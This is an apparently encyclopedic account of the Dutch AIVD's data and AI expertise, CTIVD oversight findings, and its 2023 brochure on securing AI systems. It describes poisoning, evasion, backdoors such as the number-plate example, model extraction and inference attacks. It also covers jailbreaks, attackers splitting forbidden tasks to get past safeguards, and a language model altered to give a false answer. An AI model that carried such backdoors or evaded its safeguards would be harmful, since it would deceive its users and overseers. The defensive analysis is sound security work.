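# The AIVD's in-house AI expertise and the team behind its AI security guidance

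## The AIVD and its technical staff before 2023

The General Intelligence and Security Service (Algemene Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst, AIVD) is the civilian intelligence and security service of the Netherlands. It is part of the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations and is based in Zoetermeer, near The Hague. A separate service, the MIVD, does comparable work for the armed forces. In February 2023 the AIVD published a brochure, *AI systems: Develop them securely*, on how developers can protect AI systems from attack. By then it had employed software developers and data analysts for years, but most of their work is secret. Public information about them comes partly from recruitment publicity and partly from the CTIVD, the independent committee that checks whether the AIVD and the MIVD act lawfully. The committee's findings are stronger evidence because its staff can examine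 the services' systems and internal papers.

### Intelligence, security and the two technical units

The AIVD's web page *Tasks and areas of interest* lists six tasks under the Wiv 2017, the Dutch law that sets the duties and powers of the two services. The AIVD investigates people and organisations, gathers intelligence on other countries, writes risk and threat analyses, carries out security screenings, promotes the security of vital sectors and, on request, reports on data it has processed about designated persons or bodies. Until 2002 the service was called the BVD and had a domestic remit. According to *Binnenlandse Veiligheidsdienst (BVD)*, a reference page of the Federation of American Scientists, a revised law then gave it a mandate to gather intelligence abroad, and its name changed to reflect this.

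The NBV, or National Communications Security Agency (NCSA) in English, handles the protective side. It dates from mid-1960, according to Crypto Museum's *Nationaal Bureau voor de Verbindingsbeveiliging*, and began as an independent body under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its staff look after the security of government and military communications, advise users and supply the secret keys that encryption equipment needs. A royal decree, the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 13 december 2000* (2000), moved this task to the BVD on 1 January 2001, along with the bureau's people, equipment and budget. According to the explanatory note, this was because information technology had spread the need for secure connections to every department that handled state secrets, and the BVD already had the legal duty of promoting the protection of such secrets. Secure connections had previously mattered most to Foreign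 Affairs, which housed the bureau, and to Defence, which paid for most of it.

In a later brochure, the NBV describes itself as unique because it combines specialist security knowledge with the AIVD's intelligence position, and says it uses this combination against hostile states and other advanced attackers. The decree of 2000 was based on legal competence and did not mention this benefit.

The second unit, the Joint Sigint Cyber Unit (JSCU), belongs to both the AIVD and the MIVD. "Sigint", or signals intelligence, means collecting and processing intelligence from telecommunications. In *Joint Sigint Cyber Unit, AIVD-MIVD partnership in de praktijk* (Magazine nationale veiligheid en crisisbeheersing, 2015), the two services define "cyber" as intelligence and security relating to computer networks. In *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2014), the responsible ministers, Plasterk and Hennis-Plasschaert,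 told parliament that the decision to merge this work dated from 2011 and that the unit had started on 15 June 2014, absorbing the older National Sigint Organisation.

The two ministers signed the founding agreement, the AIVD and MIVD's *Convenant AIVD*, on 3 July 2014. Under the agreement, the JSCU acquires data from technical sources and makes them searchable so that analysts can find connections within and between sources. It supports analysis, chiefly through data analysis, language skills and research into cyber threats, and must also innovate and develop knowledge in its fields. Data analysis was therefore one of the unit's formal tasks almost four years before the Wiv 2017 took effect. *Project Symbolon completed* (blog.cyberwar.nl, 2013) carries a translated report from the newspaper NRC Handelsblad that some 350 people would work at the unit. This figure is a forecast and does not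 separate data analysts from linguists or radio specialists.

### Automated data analysis under the Wiv 2017

The Wiv 2017 came into force on 1 May 2018. Kieboom (2021) points out in the Leiden master's thesis *De semantiek van data-techniek* that it was the first Dutch intelligence law to use the term "automated data analysis". The term covers using a computer to search, compare or combine data the service already holds, or to build a profile and pick out the people who fit it. Bert Hubert, a former regulator of the services, summarises the general power in berthub.eu's *Dutch Intelligence and Security Law* as automated analysis and "machine learning" on all data. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

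Two articles of the law govern this work, and the CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III* (2019), also known as report 66, explains the difference. Article 50 applies when staff want to identify people or organisations by automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception. Metadata are data about a communication (who contacted whom, when, from where) rather than its content. The minister must give permission for this analysis, and a separate review committee, the TIB, must find that permission lawful before the work starts. Article 60 applies to everything else, from a simple search to profiling, and requires neither step. An analyst can compare two lists of telephone numbers from earlier investigations under article 60, but she needs an article 50 permission to run intercepted metadata through a program to discover who is behind an unknown number.

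While the bill was before parliament, an amendment challenged this lighter regime. Ministers advised the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, against it. They argued that automated analysis under article 60 only compares data the services already hold. They also pointed to a safeguard that bars anyone from taking a measure against a person solely on the basis of automated analysis, so a human must always be involved. In November 2019, however, the CTIVD found a higher risk of unlawful conduct under article 60, the ordinary power, than under article 50. It rated the risk under article 50 as medium for both services and the risk under article 60 as high, except for the AIVD's control over how its analysis techniques worked, which it rated as medium. The services had adopted a policy on the subject only that October.

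Meanwhile, the TIB had judged every request the AIVD had submitted so far under article 50 to be unlawful, while the MIVD had obtained permission in support of military operations. The dispute was about how detailed a request had to be. A broadly worded request lets analysts try several analyses without coming back for permission, but the minister and the TIB can assess it properly only if they know the investigation, the purpose, the kinds of analysis and the datasets. Kieboom, who interviewed people involved, attributes the dispute to the law not defining its own term. Overseers widened the definition to attach safeguards to more kinds of processing, until the AIVD considered it unworkable. Analysts also tend to discover how they can use the data during an investigation, which makes the work hard to describe beforehand. By 2021, in Kieboom's account, the use of article 50 had reached a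 stalemate.

### Developers, recruitment and published code

Early signs of the technical staff the services wanted come from job advertisements and hearsay. blog.cyberwar.nl's *June 15th 2014* (2014) noted a vacancy at the JSCU's decryption bureau for a scientific researcher in cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes. International Business Times' *Dutch secret service recruiting computer scientists as nation-state hackers* relates a single account, from a graduate of Delft University of Technology. He said that two people with ministry badges approached him at a gym, told him they had read his thesis on computer security, and offered him several jobs, one of them at the new unit.

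The Next Web's *This is what it's like to be a developer* (2020), published on 25 March 2020, gives a fuller, though friendly, picture. It is an interview with an AIVD software developer under the assumed name Melanie. She had studied biomedical sciences and joined as a trainee, drawn by the chance to learn the programming language Go. She built applications that make public and intercepted data easy to search, and was then working on a tool to analyse the social media presence of people under scrutiny over time. She had to learn how intelligence officers work and what they need from the data, and keep the processing within strict privacy rules. Women made up 59 percent of the service, but 80 percent of the IT staff were male. Melanie hoped to deepen her knowledge of data science, which was a separate department.

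The article includes a line inviting readers to apply for a job and is best read as recruitment publicity. It is still good evidence that the AIVD had a data science department by March 2020, separate from its software developers, and was willing to train people from other fields. The interview does not give the department's headcount or describe its methods, and it does not discuss machine learning.

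On 22 April 2021, the JSCU opened a public page on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The first item, announced in the AIVD's *Joint Sigint Cyber Unit on GitHub* (2021), was a basic configuration for logging on Windows computers. It sets which events to record so that an organisation can spot an intruder early, and anyone could use it free of charge. By 2024 the unit had added a script for detecting malware called COATHANGER. These releases are also publicity, but outside specialists can check them line by line. They demonstrate skill in network defence but provide little evidence of expertise in data science.

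### The CTIVD's test of the logs

The CTIVD had found the AIVD's logging of its own data work inadequate. In October and November 2018 technical specialists from the committee's ICT unit requested the log files of three applications on the AIVD's data platform, which MIVD staff also used. The applications were a search tool, a tool for network analysis (finding links between people or devices) and a tool for running database queries. The specialists wanted to check whether each analysis of intercepted metadata fell within a permission under article 50, but they could not determine this from the logs.

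They repeated the exercise in September 2019 with two of those applications, four others on the AIVD network and one at the MIVD. The network-analysis tool now recorded the datasets and the legal power behind each result, but not the filters an analyst had applied or, in a few cases, the analyst's identity. The query tool's logging had not changed. Two of the newly examined applications let staff run almost any form of automated analysis on the datasets they could access. Neither recorded what staff did, and the AIVD had no complete list of who could use the two applications.

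The records were incomplete but still revealed breaches. For one application, the specialists combined logs with staff lists and found that a few AIVD and MIVD employees had analysed metadata from bulk interception without an approved request. The CTIVD called this unlawful. The AIVD had already reached the same conclusion and opened its own inquiry. Its developers were also building an application to link permissions to investigations, teams and individual employees, but adequate internal control was not yet possible.

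The same report is complimentary about the technical staff. The specialists described them as professional and driven, and credited them with adapting complex systems to the new law under considerable time pressure and sometimes with limited means. They also found the AIVD's and JSCU's infrastructure clearly ahead of the MIVD's. A parallel check on how the services delete data suggests why good engineers could coexist with poor control. The AIVD had designed a well-considered and largely automatic system for labelling data and destroying what was irrelevant. Yet developers in different parts of the organisation had built the applications with a good deal of freedom, and the resulting variety made central checks difficult. (The committee also judged unlawful the AIVD's decision to keep certain bulk datasets, large collections mostly about people who are of no interest to the service.)

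This evidence suggests that in 2019 the AIVD was better at building analytical tools than at accounting for their use. The samples tested only logs and permissions, and the CTIVD said it would assess the workings of the services' algorithms and models in later technical inspections.

### Automated open-source research

The CTIVD's next relevant report, *Automated OSINT* (report 74, 2021), covers tools for searching public and commercially available information, known as open-source intelligence (OSINT). It covers the period from 1 July 2020 to 31 March 2021. With such a tool, an employee can enter a name or telephone number once and search up to hundreds of sources together. These can include social media, leaked user data and location data from advertising in mobile apps. A supplier may merge several collections into one dataset with billions of records.

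The AIVD hardly used these tools. One team, responsible for spotting new targets, was testing a tool from an outside supplier and used it twice in operations. The service's data analysts used a second purchased tool several times. A specialised open-source department used none. Article 38 requires permission when a search is likely to produce a more or less complete picture of some part of a person's private life. The MIVD invoked it 73 times for searches with automated tools and the AIVD once, which is the clearest measure of how much each service used them. The military service's IT systems had lagged in 2019, but it used the tools much more because its specialists had made them part of their routine. Both AIVD tools that the CTIVD describes were bought, although Melanie had spoken of an in-house one a few months before the period began.

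The committee's main criticism of both services was that, before adopting the tools, staff had looked carefully at their operational value and security but had not sufficiently worked out how they functioned or where the underlying data came from. Without that knowledge, staff could not judge whether the intrusion on people's rights was proportionate or how far to trust the results. Under AIVD policy, a single search on a target's name could never count as systematic collection. The CTIVD disagreed, since one search with these tools can return a great deal about a person. It found that both services complied with article 60's ban on automated decisions, because an employee wrote up the results and any measure against a person could follow only from that report, often in combination with other data.

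The CTIVD (2022) recommended a clearer legal basis for automated open-source research. It also recommended, in its English wording, that the services "aim to ensure lawful data processing" when they select and acquire tools. In their reply of 8 February 2022, the ministers of the Interior and of Defence accepted every recommendation and promised a temporary assessment framework (Tweede Kamer, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD*, 2022). They also extended the safeguards of article 38 to commercial sources ahead of a change in the law, which the existing law did not require.

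The ministers noted that the CTIVD had found no unlawful conduct and only one instance of carelessness. That is accurate, but largely because the CTIVD had examined the selection of the tools and not their use in individual cases. It chose this scope because its first enquiries showed that the services had paid little attention to the legal requirements beforehand, which it thought created a large chance of unlawful use. The ministers also said that open-source research has a relatively small effect on privacy, whereas the CTIVD had concluded that the automated form intrudes more seriously than the legislator foresaw.

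The AIVD and MIVD began a pilot for the promised framework in November 2022, according to their *Beleidsreactie op brief CTIVD inzake uitkomsten pilot afweging tools OSINT* (2023). Three months later, the AIVD published its advice to AI developers.

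## The February 2023 brochure and who wrote it

The 2023 brochure has no named author. In the Dutch edition, the AIVD's *AI-systemen*, the NBV presents the text as its own and describes itself as part of the service's Resilience Unit (Unit Weerbaarheid). Readers with questions can call the AIVD and ask for the NBV, or email nbv-ai@minbzk.nl, an address at the Ministry of the Interior. The AIVD's English announcement also names only the NBV. The public record therefore doesn't identify a team leader or a separate unit for innovation and AI. The email address suggests that the NBV had someone to answer questions about AI in early 2023, but it doesn't show whether that was one adviser or a large team.

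Bas Dunnebier headed the Resilience Unit in February 2023. In a press release of 30 May 2024, the AIVD (2024) stated that he had led it for the previous four and a half years, but did not connect him with the brochure. The AIVD also announced that he would set up a Chief Science & Technology Office, which cannot have produced the advice because it did not exist then.

Other organisations disclosed more. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, published a survey of the same subject in the same month and listed all eight authors. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued comparable advice in 2022. *National Cyber Security Centre publishes machine learning security principles*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a blog post about the advice by "Kate S", the centre's data science research lead. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals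 intelligence agency, so even an intelligence agency can disclose a job title. The AIVD gave none, so outsiders cannot know whether data scientists, cryptographers or policy advisers wrote the Dutch text.

### What the NBV drew on

The NBV based its advice on its own knowledge and experience and on information from partners, naming TNO and the NCSC as examples. Nobody outside the service can check the bureau's own experience. The British influence is easy to trace because the brochure cites only one outside work, the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Both texts offer "context and structure" for decisions about system design and development and for assessing the specific threats to a system, and the Dutch sentence is close to a translation of the English one.

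The British document is much longer and is organized differently. It draws on a red teaming exercise, which examined a generic machine learning workflow as attackers would. It presents sixteen principles in the order of a system's life, from the first requirements to disposal, and gives reasons, goals and suggested methods for each. The NBV brochure condenses the subject into about a dozen pages and has nothing on how to retire a model securely, how to match a model's size to the available data, or how to control a system that goes on learning from its users.

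The NCSC was also more open about weak defences. It mentions several techniques for finding poisoned examples in a dataset or limiting their effect, but warns that it cannot confidently recommend them because most of the testing has been in academia. The brochure has no such warning about the techniques it names.

TNO's survey supports the British caution. In *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain*, Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues (2023) counted 24 publications from 2014 on attacks against AI in cyber security and more than 2,400 from 2021. They sorted the attacks into five types but could not produce a similar overview of defences, because the studies were often inconclusive or used different terms. They concluded that defences lagged behind attacks in theory and therefore also in practice. One explanation they offer is that researchers can only study a defence once they understand the attack,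 and the overview of attacks was incomplete.

TNO's five types closely resemble the NBV's, but the resemblance is not evidence that the AIVD took part in the survey. The white paper came from TNO's research on cyber and electronic warfare, and TNO's *First overview of cyberattack techniques by AI against AI* presents it as a contribution to REAIM 2023, an international summit on military AI. Neither document mentions the AIVD. The NBV acknowledges information from TNO but doesn't specify what it was.

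### Five ways to attack an AI system

The NBV uses the term adversarial AI for attacks on an AI system's data, model or input, rather than ordinary attacks on computers and networks. It considers general cyber security measures necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can mislead or sabotage a model without the owner noticing. Its five categories of attack differ mainly in when the attacker acts and how much access they need.

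Poisoning usually happens during training, when a model learns patterns from examples. The attacker inserts false data, alters existing data or corrupts the labels that describe each example. A poisoned spam filter might treat malicious links as safe. According to the AIVD brochure, the attacker needs write access to at least part of the developer's data. That is too narrow if taken literally, since anyone who makes or labels a dataset can poison it before the developer downloads it. Sometimes even the public can poison a model. The NCSC cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with users, some of whom fed it malicious material.

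An input attack, also called evasion, takes place after the developer has put the system into use. The attacker changes the model's input, not the model itself. In the NBV's example, someone sticks a post-it note on a traffic sign and a self-driving car misreads the sign. The attacker only needs a way to present input to the system, though knowledge of the model helps. Brink and colleagues distinguish four levels of such knowledge, from almost none to full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences. They also explain why results from image recognition do not carry over directly to cyber security. Changing a few pixels can make a model classify a picture of a turtle as a gun, while the picture still shows a turtle. Someone who alters malicious network traffic must still follow network protocols, and the attack must still work when it arrives.

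To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model before its owner starts using it, either in the development environment or through a supplier. The model then works normally until it receives input with a feature the attacker chose in advance.

The NBV's fourth category covers two attacks on a working model. In reverse engineering, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to map how it works, until he can run a copy in his own environment. He can then search the copy for weaknesses, for instance by testing input attacks on it. In inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data.

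Inference attacks also target the training data. In the basic version, an attacker tests whether a particular item was in it, such as one person's photograph in the training set of a facial recognition model. The AIVD brochure also describes an attacker who has someone's name, address and telephone number and uses the model to recover their missing bank account number or citizen service number. This is a form of reconstruction, so the boundary between inference and inversion is unclear. Brink and colleagues distinguish more cleanly between stealing a model and learning about its training data, but they also note that researchers had not agreed on a classification.

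### The number-plate backdoor

The most detailed example in the AIVD brochure concerns automatic number-plate recognition. An attacker wants a criminal organisation's cars to pass the cameras unrecognised. He gains access to the system on which developers are building the recognition model and adds a backdoor that makes the model fail to recognise any plate with a specific feature. The organisation then puts this feature on its own plates.

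The NBV compares the backdoor to an extra branch in a decision tree but does not say how the attacker adds it. One way, which the NCSC describes in general terms, is to tamper with the training data. The attacker might add photographs of plates with a small mark in one corner and label them as containing no plate. The model would still learn to read plates from the other photographs, but it would also learn to report no plate when the mark is present. A poisoning attack can therefore create a backdoor, although the brochure lists the two separately. Unlike in an input attack, the criminals choose a pattern and change the model to respond to it, so they do not have to search for one that happens to confuse the model.

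Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this. If the developers try the finished model on ten thousand normal plates, it will read them correctly, because none has the mark. They would have to guess the feature or find the altered behaviour inside the model. A developer who downloads a ready-made model is worse off because he does not know how others trained it, and a backdoor sometimes survives retraining on new data. The NBV considers a well-made backdoor very difficult, if not impossible, to discover. Brink and colleagues cited mathematical work from 2022 showing that invisible backdoors were possible under certain conditions, but regarded such attacks as still mainly theoretical.

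### Five principles and no checklist

The NBV's five principles concern data quality, data validation, supply chain security, robustness and auditability. The NBV says that they do not match the five attacks one to one, and that developers should apply them on top of ordinary good practice for software and networks.

Data quality means knowing where the data came from, how well structured they are and whether anyone has tampered with them. The NBV expects this to help against poisoning and input attacks in particular. To validate data from outside, developers should find out how the supplier compiled the dataset, avoid depending on a single source and keep checking for changes. This mostly protects against poisoning, but it also catches accidents. The NBV gives the example of a data provider that decides to add different labels, which makes the customer's model less accurate.

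Supply chain security is the main defence against backdoors. The safest course is to build the model or be able to assess it thoroughly, which takes a lot of knowledge, skill and time. Developers who lack the data or computing power for this should look at what guarantees a supplier offers, use trusted suppliers where possible and check samples of the data or models they bring in. The number-plate case shows that sampling can do little against a hidden trigger, so in practice most of the protection comes from choosing the right supplier.

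The robustness principle covers several measures:

- Adversarial training exposes a model to manipulated examples while it learns, so that it copes better with input attacks later.
- Detection tools try to separate manipulated input from genuine input.
- Rate limiting caps how often someone can perform an action in a given time, which slows down reverse engineering, inversion and inference because these tend to require many queries.
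- Red teaming can test a model against all five attacks.

TNO researchers had some evidence on adversarial training from their work on a detector for internet domains that attackers use to control malware. They found that adding malicious samples to the training data could improve the detector. However, Brink and colleagues caution that a detector trained on one type of malicious domain generally does worse on other types, and that nobody had yet developed a method for selecting the samples. The brochure recommends the technique without mentioning these limitations.

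The NBV and the British NCSC also differ on attacks by repeated querying. The AIVD brochure describes reverse engineering and inversion as almost undetectable. The NCSC is more hopeful and recommends logging users' queries and looking for unusual ones, since attackers often query a model much faster than normal users do. A patient attacker could query slowly enough not to stand out, but the owner would still have logs to investigate afterwards.

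Auditability, the last principle, means being able to find out why a model made a prediction. The NBV gives the example of checking whether an image model recognises horses or is reacting to an inconspicuous watermark on the photographs. A developer who can tell the difference can write better tests, and may notice the effects of poisoning or a backdoor. According to the NCSC, detailed output can also help an attacker, so engineers should see more of it than ordinary users. The NBV does not mention this risk. Its use of "auditability" is also narrower than the word suggests, because it covers explanations of a model's predictions but not records of who used the model and how. In 2019 the CTIVD had found the AIVD's own applications deficient in such record-keeping.

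The NBV deliberately offers no checklist because it feared that readers who had ticked every item would think they were finished, while attacks continue to develop. It also saw no set of measures that would make every system safe. It advises organisations to start with the consequences if their model fails or is stolen, decide how much risk they accept, and be strict where the damage would be greatest. The principles are meant to get AI specialists and cyber security specialists talking to each other. The NBV's reasoning is sound, and TNO's findings indicate that a list of proven defences would also have been hard to compile in early 2023. Without a checklist, however, an organisation cannot easily tell whether it has done enough. A machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that even the longer British principles were "vague" on details.

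### How much expertise the text shows

The brochure is a competent introduction. Whoever wrote it knew the main types of attack, could explain them to readers from two professions and picked examples that a customs or police service would recognise. Most of this knowledge was available in published work, including the British principles.

The more technical passages are thin. Under data quality, the AIVD brochure lists data transformations, gradient shaping and "NULL-labeling" as ways of processing data to make manipulation harder, and explains none of them. Gradient shaping changes how the model is trained, not the data. It restricts the adjustments that training examples make to the model, which keeps a few poisoned examples from changing the model much. NULL-labeling gives a model an extra category for suspicious input, so that it does not have to assign a manipulated image to a real category.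 A specialist would probably have separated these methods or said more about them, but the error may equally have come from an editor shortening a longer text.

The brochure contains no tests, measurements or incidents of the NBV's own, whereas TNO's much shorter discussion of defences refers to an experiment. A public case would also have illustrated the supply chain principle well. NCSC's *Thinking about security AI systems* describes one from December 2022, two months before the brochure came out, in which malicious files posing as part of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, appeared in a public software repository. An intelligence service may have good reasons to keep its own cases secret, so their absence does not prove that it had none. But the brochure is evidence only of familiarity with the research, not of practical experience in attacking or defending AI systems.

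The brochure's list of attacks omits prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Prompt injection fits the NBV's broad definition of an input attack, since the attacker changes only the input. But the brochure describes subtle alterations that people may miss, and nearly all its examples are systems that classify or detect things. The British principles and the TNO survey do not list prompt injection either, so the NBV was no less up to date than its sources on this point.

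Input attacks have since become much easier to attempt. TNO's *Cybersecure AI*, which discusses AI models from 2026, lists both jailbreak prompts and adversarial inputs as causes of incorrect output and data leaks. A jailbreak prompt is a message that gets a language model to ignore its rules. It can be written in ordinary sentences, whereas misleading an image classifier usually takes calculation. TNO adds that independent methods for assessing AI security remain limited, which leaves developers with few ways to check whether their defences work.

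## Why an intelligence service advises AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The Wiv 2017 already gives the AIVD the task of promoting security measures, so the service needs no special reason to advise Dutch organisations. It has still explained publicly why it concerns itself with AI. In 2023 it warned developers that attackers could tamper with their systems. From 2024 its emphasis shifted towards how attackers could use AI themselves.

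### The reasons given in 2023

*AI systems* (2023), the AIVD's English announcement of the brochure, says that more organisations are using AI because it can help them work faster and better, and that the technology is developing so quickly that they need to think about security from the start. The brochure adds that developers cannot simply add security afterwards. The AIVD's examples are a freight scanner that lets weapons through and a malware detector that no longer works because it learned from the wrong data, in both cases without the owner noticing in time. People other than the owner also depend on such systems, which helps to explain why a government would care about a private company's model.

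The AIVD believes it differs from an ordinary cyber security agency because the NBV combines security expertise with an intelligence position. Together with partners such as the MIVD and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, the bureau helps the government, vital sectors and companies protect sensitive information, including state secrets. Vital sectors are those, such as energy and telecommunications, whose failure could seriously disrupt society.

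In theory, intelligence officers discover how a foreign state's hackers operate, and the NBV turns this into advice that does not reveal the source, so that organisations can defend themselves against something they would not otherwise have known about. The AIVD has done this in other fields. According to its annual report for 2025, it found malware called FlowCloud on the mobile devices of people who travelled to China for work, and then published advice on the risk of infection during such trips. The 2023 brochure reports no comparable discovery and names no hostile state, so readers cannot tell whether secret intelligence shaped its advice.

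### From attacks on AI to attacks with AI

In June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's public release, the AIVD published an expert blog on AI with the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the RDI, the government inspectorate for digital infrastructure. Its title was a question about whether AI was a crucial moment in history or hype.

In November 2023 the British NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI system development, the main international initiative of that year. Agencies from 16 other countries endorsed them. France and Germany took part, but no Dutch agency did. This need not mean that the Dutch disagreed, since the guidelines rest on the same idea of building in security from the start.

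The AIVD and the RDI returned to the subject, this time without the National Cyber Security Centre, in *Generatieve AI*, a brochure dated September 2024. They present it as a sequel to the blog and the 2023 brochure, and justify it by their knowledge and expertise, without citing secret intelligence. They answer the question in the blog's title by saying that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, will transform cyber security so much that existing approaches will not be enough.

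They base this on four properties of the technology. Attacks can develop faster and become more complex, which puts methods once reserved for states within reach of criminals. Attackers can automatically tailor an attack to its target, so defences that look for known patterns may miss it. A single attacker with limited means can cause damage on a much larger scale. AI can also work with less human involvement.

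On this last property, AIVD and RDI distinguish between "task deduction", in which a system splits an assignment into subtasks, and "task diversity", in which one system does several kinds of work, such as producing text and video. They expect systems to increasingly combine the two, which would make unexpected and unwanted behaviour more likely. Organisations should therefore decide what they use a system for and what it may do on its own. A program that summarises incoming email and may also delete files and send replies can do much more harm when it goes wrong than one that only summarises.

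The brochure's main tool is the "AI Cybersecurity Quadrant", which sorts risks and opportunities by whether someone is attacking or defending and whether AI is the target or the tool.

| | AI as the target | AI as the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Misleading a model, planting a backdoor, extracting training data | Deepfake fraud, personalised phishing, searching for vulnerabilities, writing malware |
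| Defence | Protecting a system's data, tools, algorithms and infrastructure | Detecting attacks, combining threat information, responding automatically |

The 2023 brochure dealt almost entirely with AI as the target. The quadrant adds AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, along with the prediction that organisations will inevitably have to use generative AI to defend themselves because attackers are using it too. The 2024 brochure also covers dependence on suppliers in more detail. An organisation that relies on someone else's model may lose control of sensitive data or find it hard to switch to a competitor. AIVD and RDI write that most leading models come from countries outside Europe, where the European AI Act will not apply. This could mislead a buyer, because the Act does cover foreign providers that offer their models on the European market.

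AIVD and RDI offer little evidence. They mention SWE-agent as an early example of a system that splits up assignments, and cite Stanford University research on poor compliance with the AI Act, but they describe no specific attack and give no figures. Most of their claims concern what AI can or might do. That is a reasonable basis for urging organisations to prepare, but weak support for concluding that current defences fall short.

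The brochure also does not mention prompt injection by name, although by September 2024 this was a well-known weakness of the systems it covers. AIVD and RDI promised factsheets with more detail.

### The threat analysis of December 2024

Three months later, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV (the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security) published a much longer assessment, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. They judged that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, because it lets people do things with less knowledge, time and money than before. In their view, the threat comes from the people who use AI and what they intend, not from the technology itself.

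Many of the findings behind the phrase "nearly all existing threats" are less alarming than it sounds. AIVD, MIVD and NCTV examined six national security interests, from the country's territory to the international legal order, but did not try to establish how large a threat AI poses to any of them. They saw no malicious actors using AI to damage the Dutch environment, and no substantial threat yet to people's physical safety. They cited tests in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the language models of the time could not produce biological weapons, but noted that other researchers had used generative AI to design active proteins that do not occur in nature. They thought it very likely that al-Qaeda and ISIS were making propaganda with AI, but doubted that this would lead more people to radicalise. They thought it very unlikely that AI taking control over people would ever affect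 national security, but did not rule it out.

On cyberattacks, the subject closest to the NBV's work, they acknowledged that AI's influence was "not clearly visible". But language models could help attackers gather information about a target, write flawless phishing emails in a language they don't speak, and produce malware. Most technology companies build in safeguards against such use, but attackers had already evaded some of them by splitting a forbidden task into separate steps.

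The clearest evidence from the services' own work concerns disinformation. In July 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the Dutch police helped disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X. Most of the rest comes with references. The main text has more than 120 numbered notes, and its account of an Israeli targeting system, for instance, relies on reports in The Guardian. Outsiders can therefore check much of the analysis, but a university institute could also have written much of it from the same public sources. Secret intelligence may have influenced which public sources the services trusted, but readers cannot tell.

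The analysis is written for a broad public and contains little practical advice for developers, but it gives a real example of a problem that the NBV had illustrated with an invented one. In July 2023, researchers altered an open-source language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but still did other tasks normally. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change, as it would the number-plate backdoor in the 2023 brochure.

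The analysis also explains more fully why the earlier advice was to choose trusted suppliers. Chinese companies have to cooperate with their country's intelligence services, so those services may obtain information that a Dutch firm entrusts to a Chinese AI product. In the most extreme case, a foreign government could use AI applications in vital infrastructure for sabotage. A supplier can therefore be a risk even if its product works well and contains no backdoor on delivery.

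### AI in the annual reports and the plan for 2026

In its annual report for 2024, the AIVD says it publishes on AI and quantum technology because it looks ahead to technologies that could increase threats or help keep the country safe, and because it believes that independent knowledge, available to everyone, can make society more resilient. It had also noticed that the government, vital sectors and high-tech companies were asking for advice more often, though they did not always act on it. They seemed more aware than in any earlier year that foreign states were targeting them.

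The same report gives another reason to protect AI developers. China wants to lead the world in AI, among other fields, and tries to obtain Western knowledge by recruiting scientists and employees and by hacking companies, many of them Dutch. Spies may therefore be interested even in a developer who has never sold a system to the government. The 2023 brochure mentions the theft of models and intellectual property, but does not link this to any country's ambitions.

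The AIVD's report for 2025, published in April 2026, describes technology as a crown jewel, a weapon and a shield. Attackers with limited technical knowledge can use generative AI to automate a growing part of their work, and defenders can do the same. In December 2024 the service could not yet see a clear influence of AI on the development of new attack methods. It now writes that AI is speeding up this development considerably, but gives no case or figure to support the claim. It also reports more incidents involving zero days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about), but does not attribute the increase to AI.

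The accompanying advice is surprisingly traditional. The AIVD quotes the NCTV's 2025 assessment of Dutch cyber security, to which it contributed. The assessment's advice to the average organisation is to get basic protection in order first rather than fixate on the complex threat landscape. This seems to conflict with the September 2024 claim that generative AI requires a new approach. The two are compatible if the new measures are added to the basic ones, as AIVD and RDI intended, but a small company with little money would do better to follow the NCTV's advice.

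The AIVD found in 2025 that high-tech companies were often well aware of the threat but had difficulty working out what it meant for them, and some took broad measures that were unrealistically expensive. The service can tell companies who is after their knowledge, but they have to decide for themselves what they most need to protect. The NBV took the same position in 2023, when it declined to provide a checklist. Published advice also reaches organisations with which the AIVD has no direct contact.

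*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), a letter to parliament of 18 December 2025, outlines the plan for 2026. It repeats the NBV's argument about combining intelligence with expertise almost unchanged. The recipients of advice now include research and educational institutions as well as the government, vital sectors and business. The letter does not mention AI by name, and AI is not on the AIVD's list of subjects it advised on in 2025, which includes foreign travel, offshore wind energy and messaging apps. The list is not exhaustive and the full plan is secret, so the service may well have continued its work on AI as part of its general advice on cyber security.

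### The tension between attacking and defending

The Wiv 2017 also allows the AIVD, with permission, to break into other people's computers. The service describes itself as an intelligence, security and sigint service in one, a combination it considers unique in the world and a strength. The combination also creates a conflict of interest.

Suppose that AIVD staff discover a pattern of network traffic that makes a widely used AI malware detector overlook an intruder. If they tell the maker, every user gets a repair, including the foreign states and criminal networks that the service investigates. If they keep quiet, they can use the weakness to enter a target's network, but Dutch ministries and hospitals with the same detector remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. An incident in the summer of 2025 illustrates the possible damage. Attackers used unknown flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product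 that lets employees work from home, against the Public Prosecution Service and others, and disrupted the prosecutors' daily work. Nothing in the AIVD's account suggests that it knew of these flaws beforehand.

The service answers publicly that knowing how attackers work makes it better at defence. The FlowCloud case supports this, but it does not settle what should happen when the two tasks require opposite decisions. The AIVD does not explain in either of its AI brochures how it decides whether to report a flaw. Disclosure rules could largely meet the objection if they specified who weighs the interests and whether anyone outside the service reviews the outcome. The secret directive in which ministers set the services' intelligence priorities is not an obvious place for such rules because, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, it does not cover resilience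 work.

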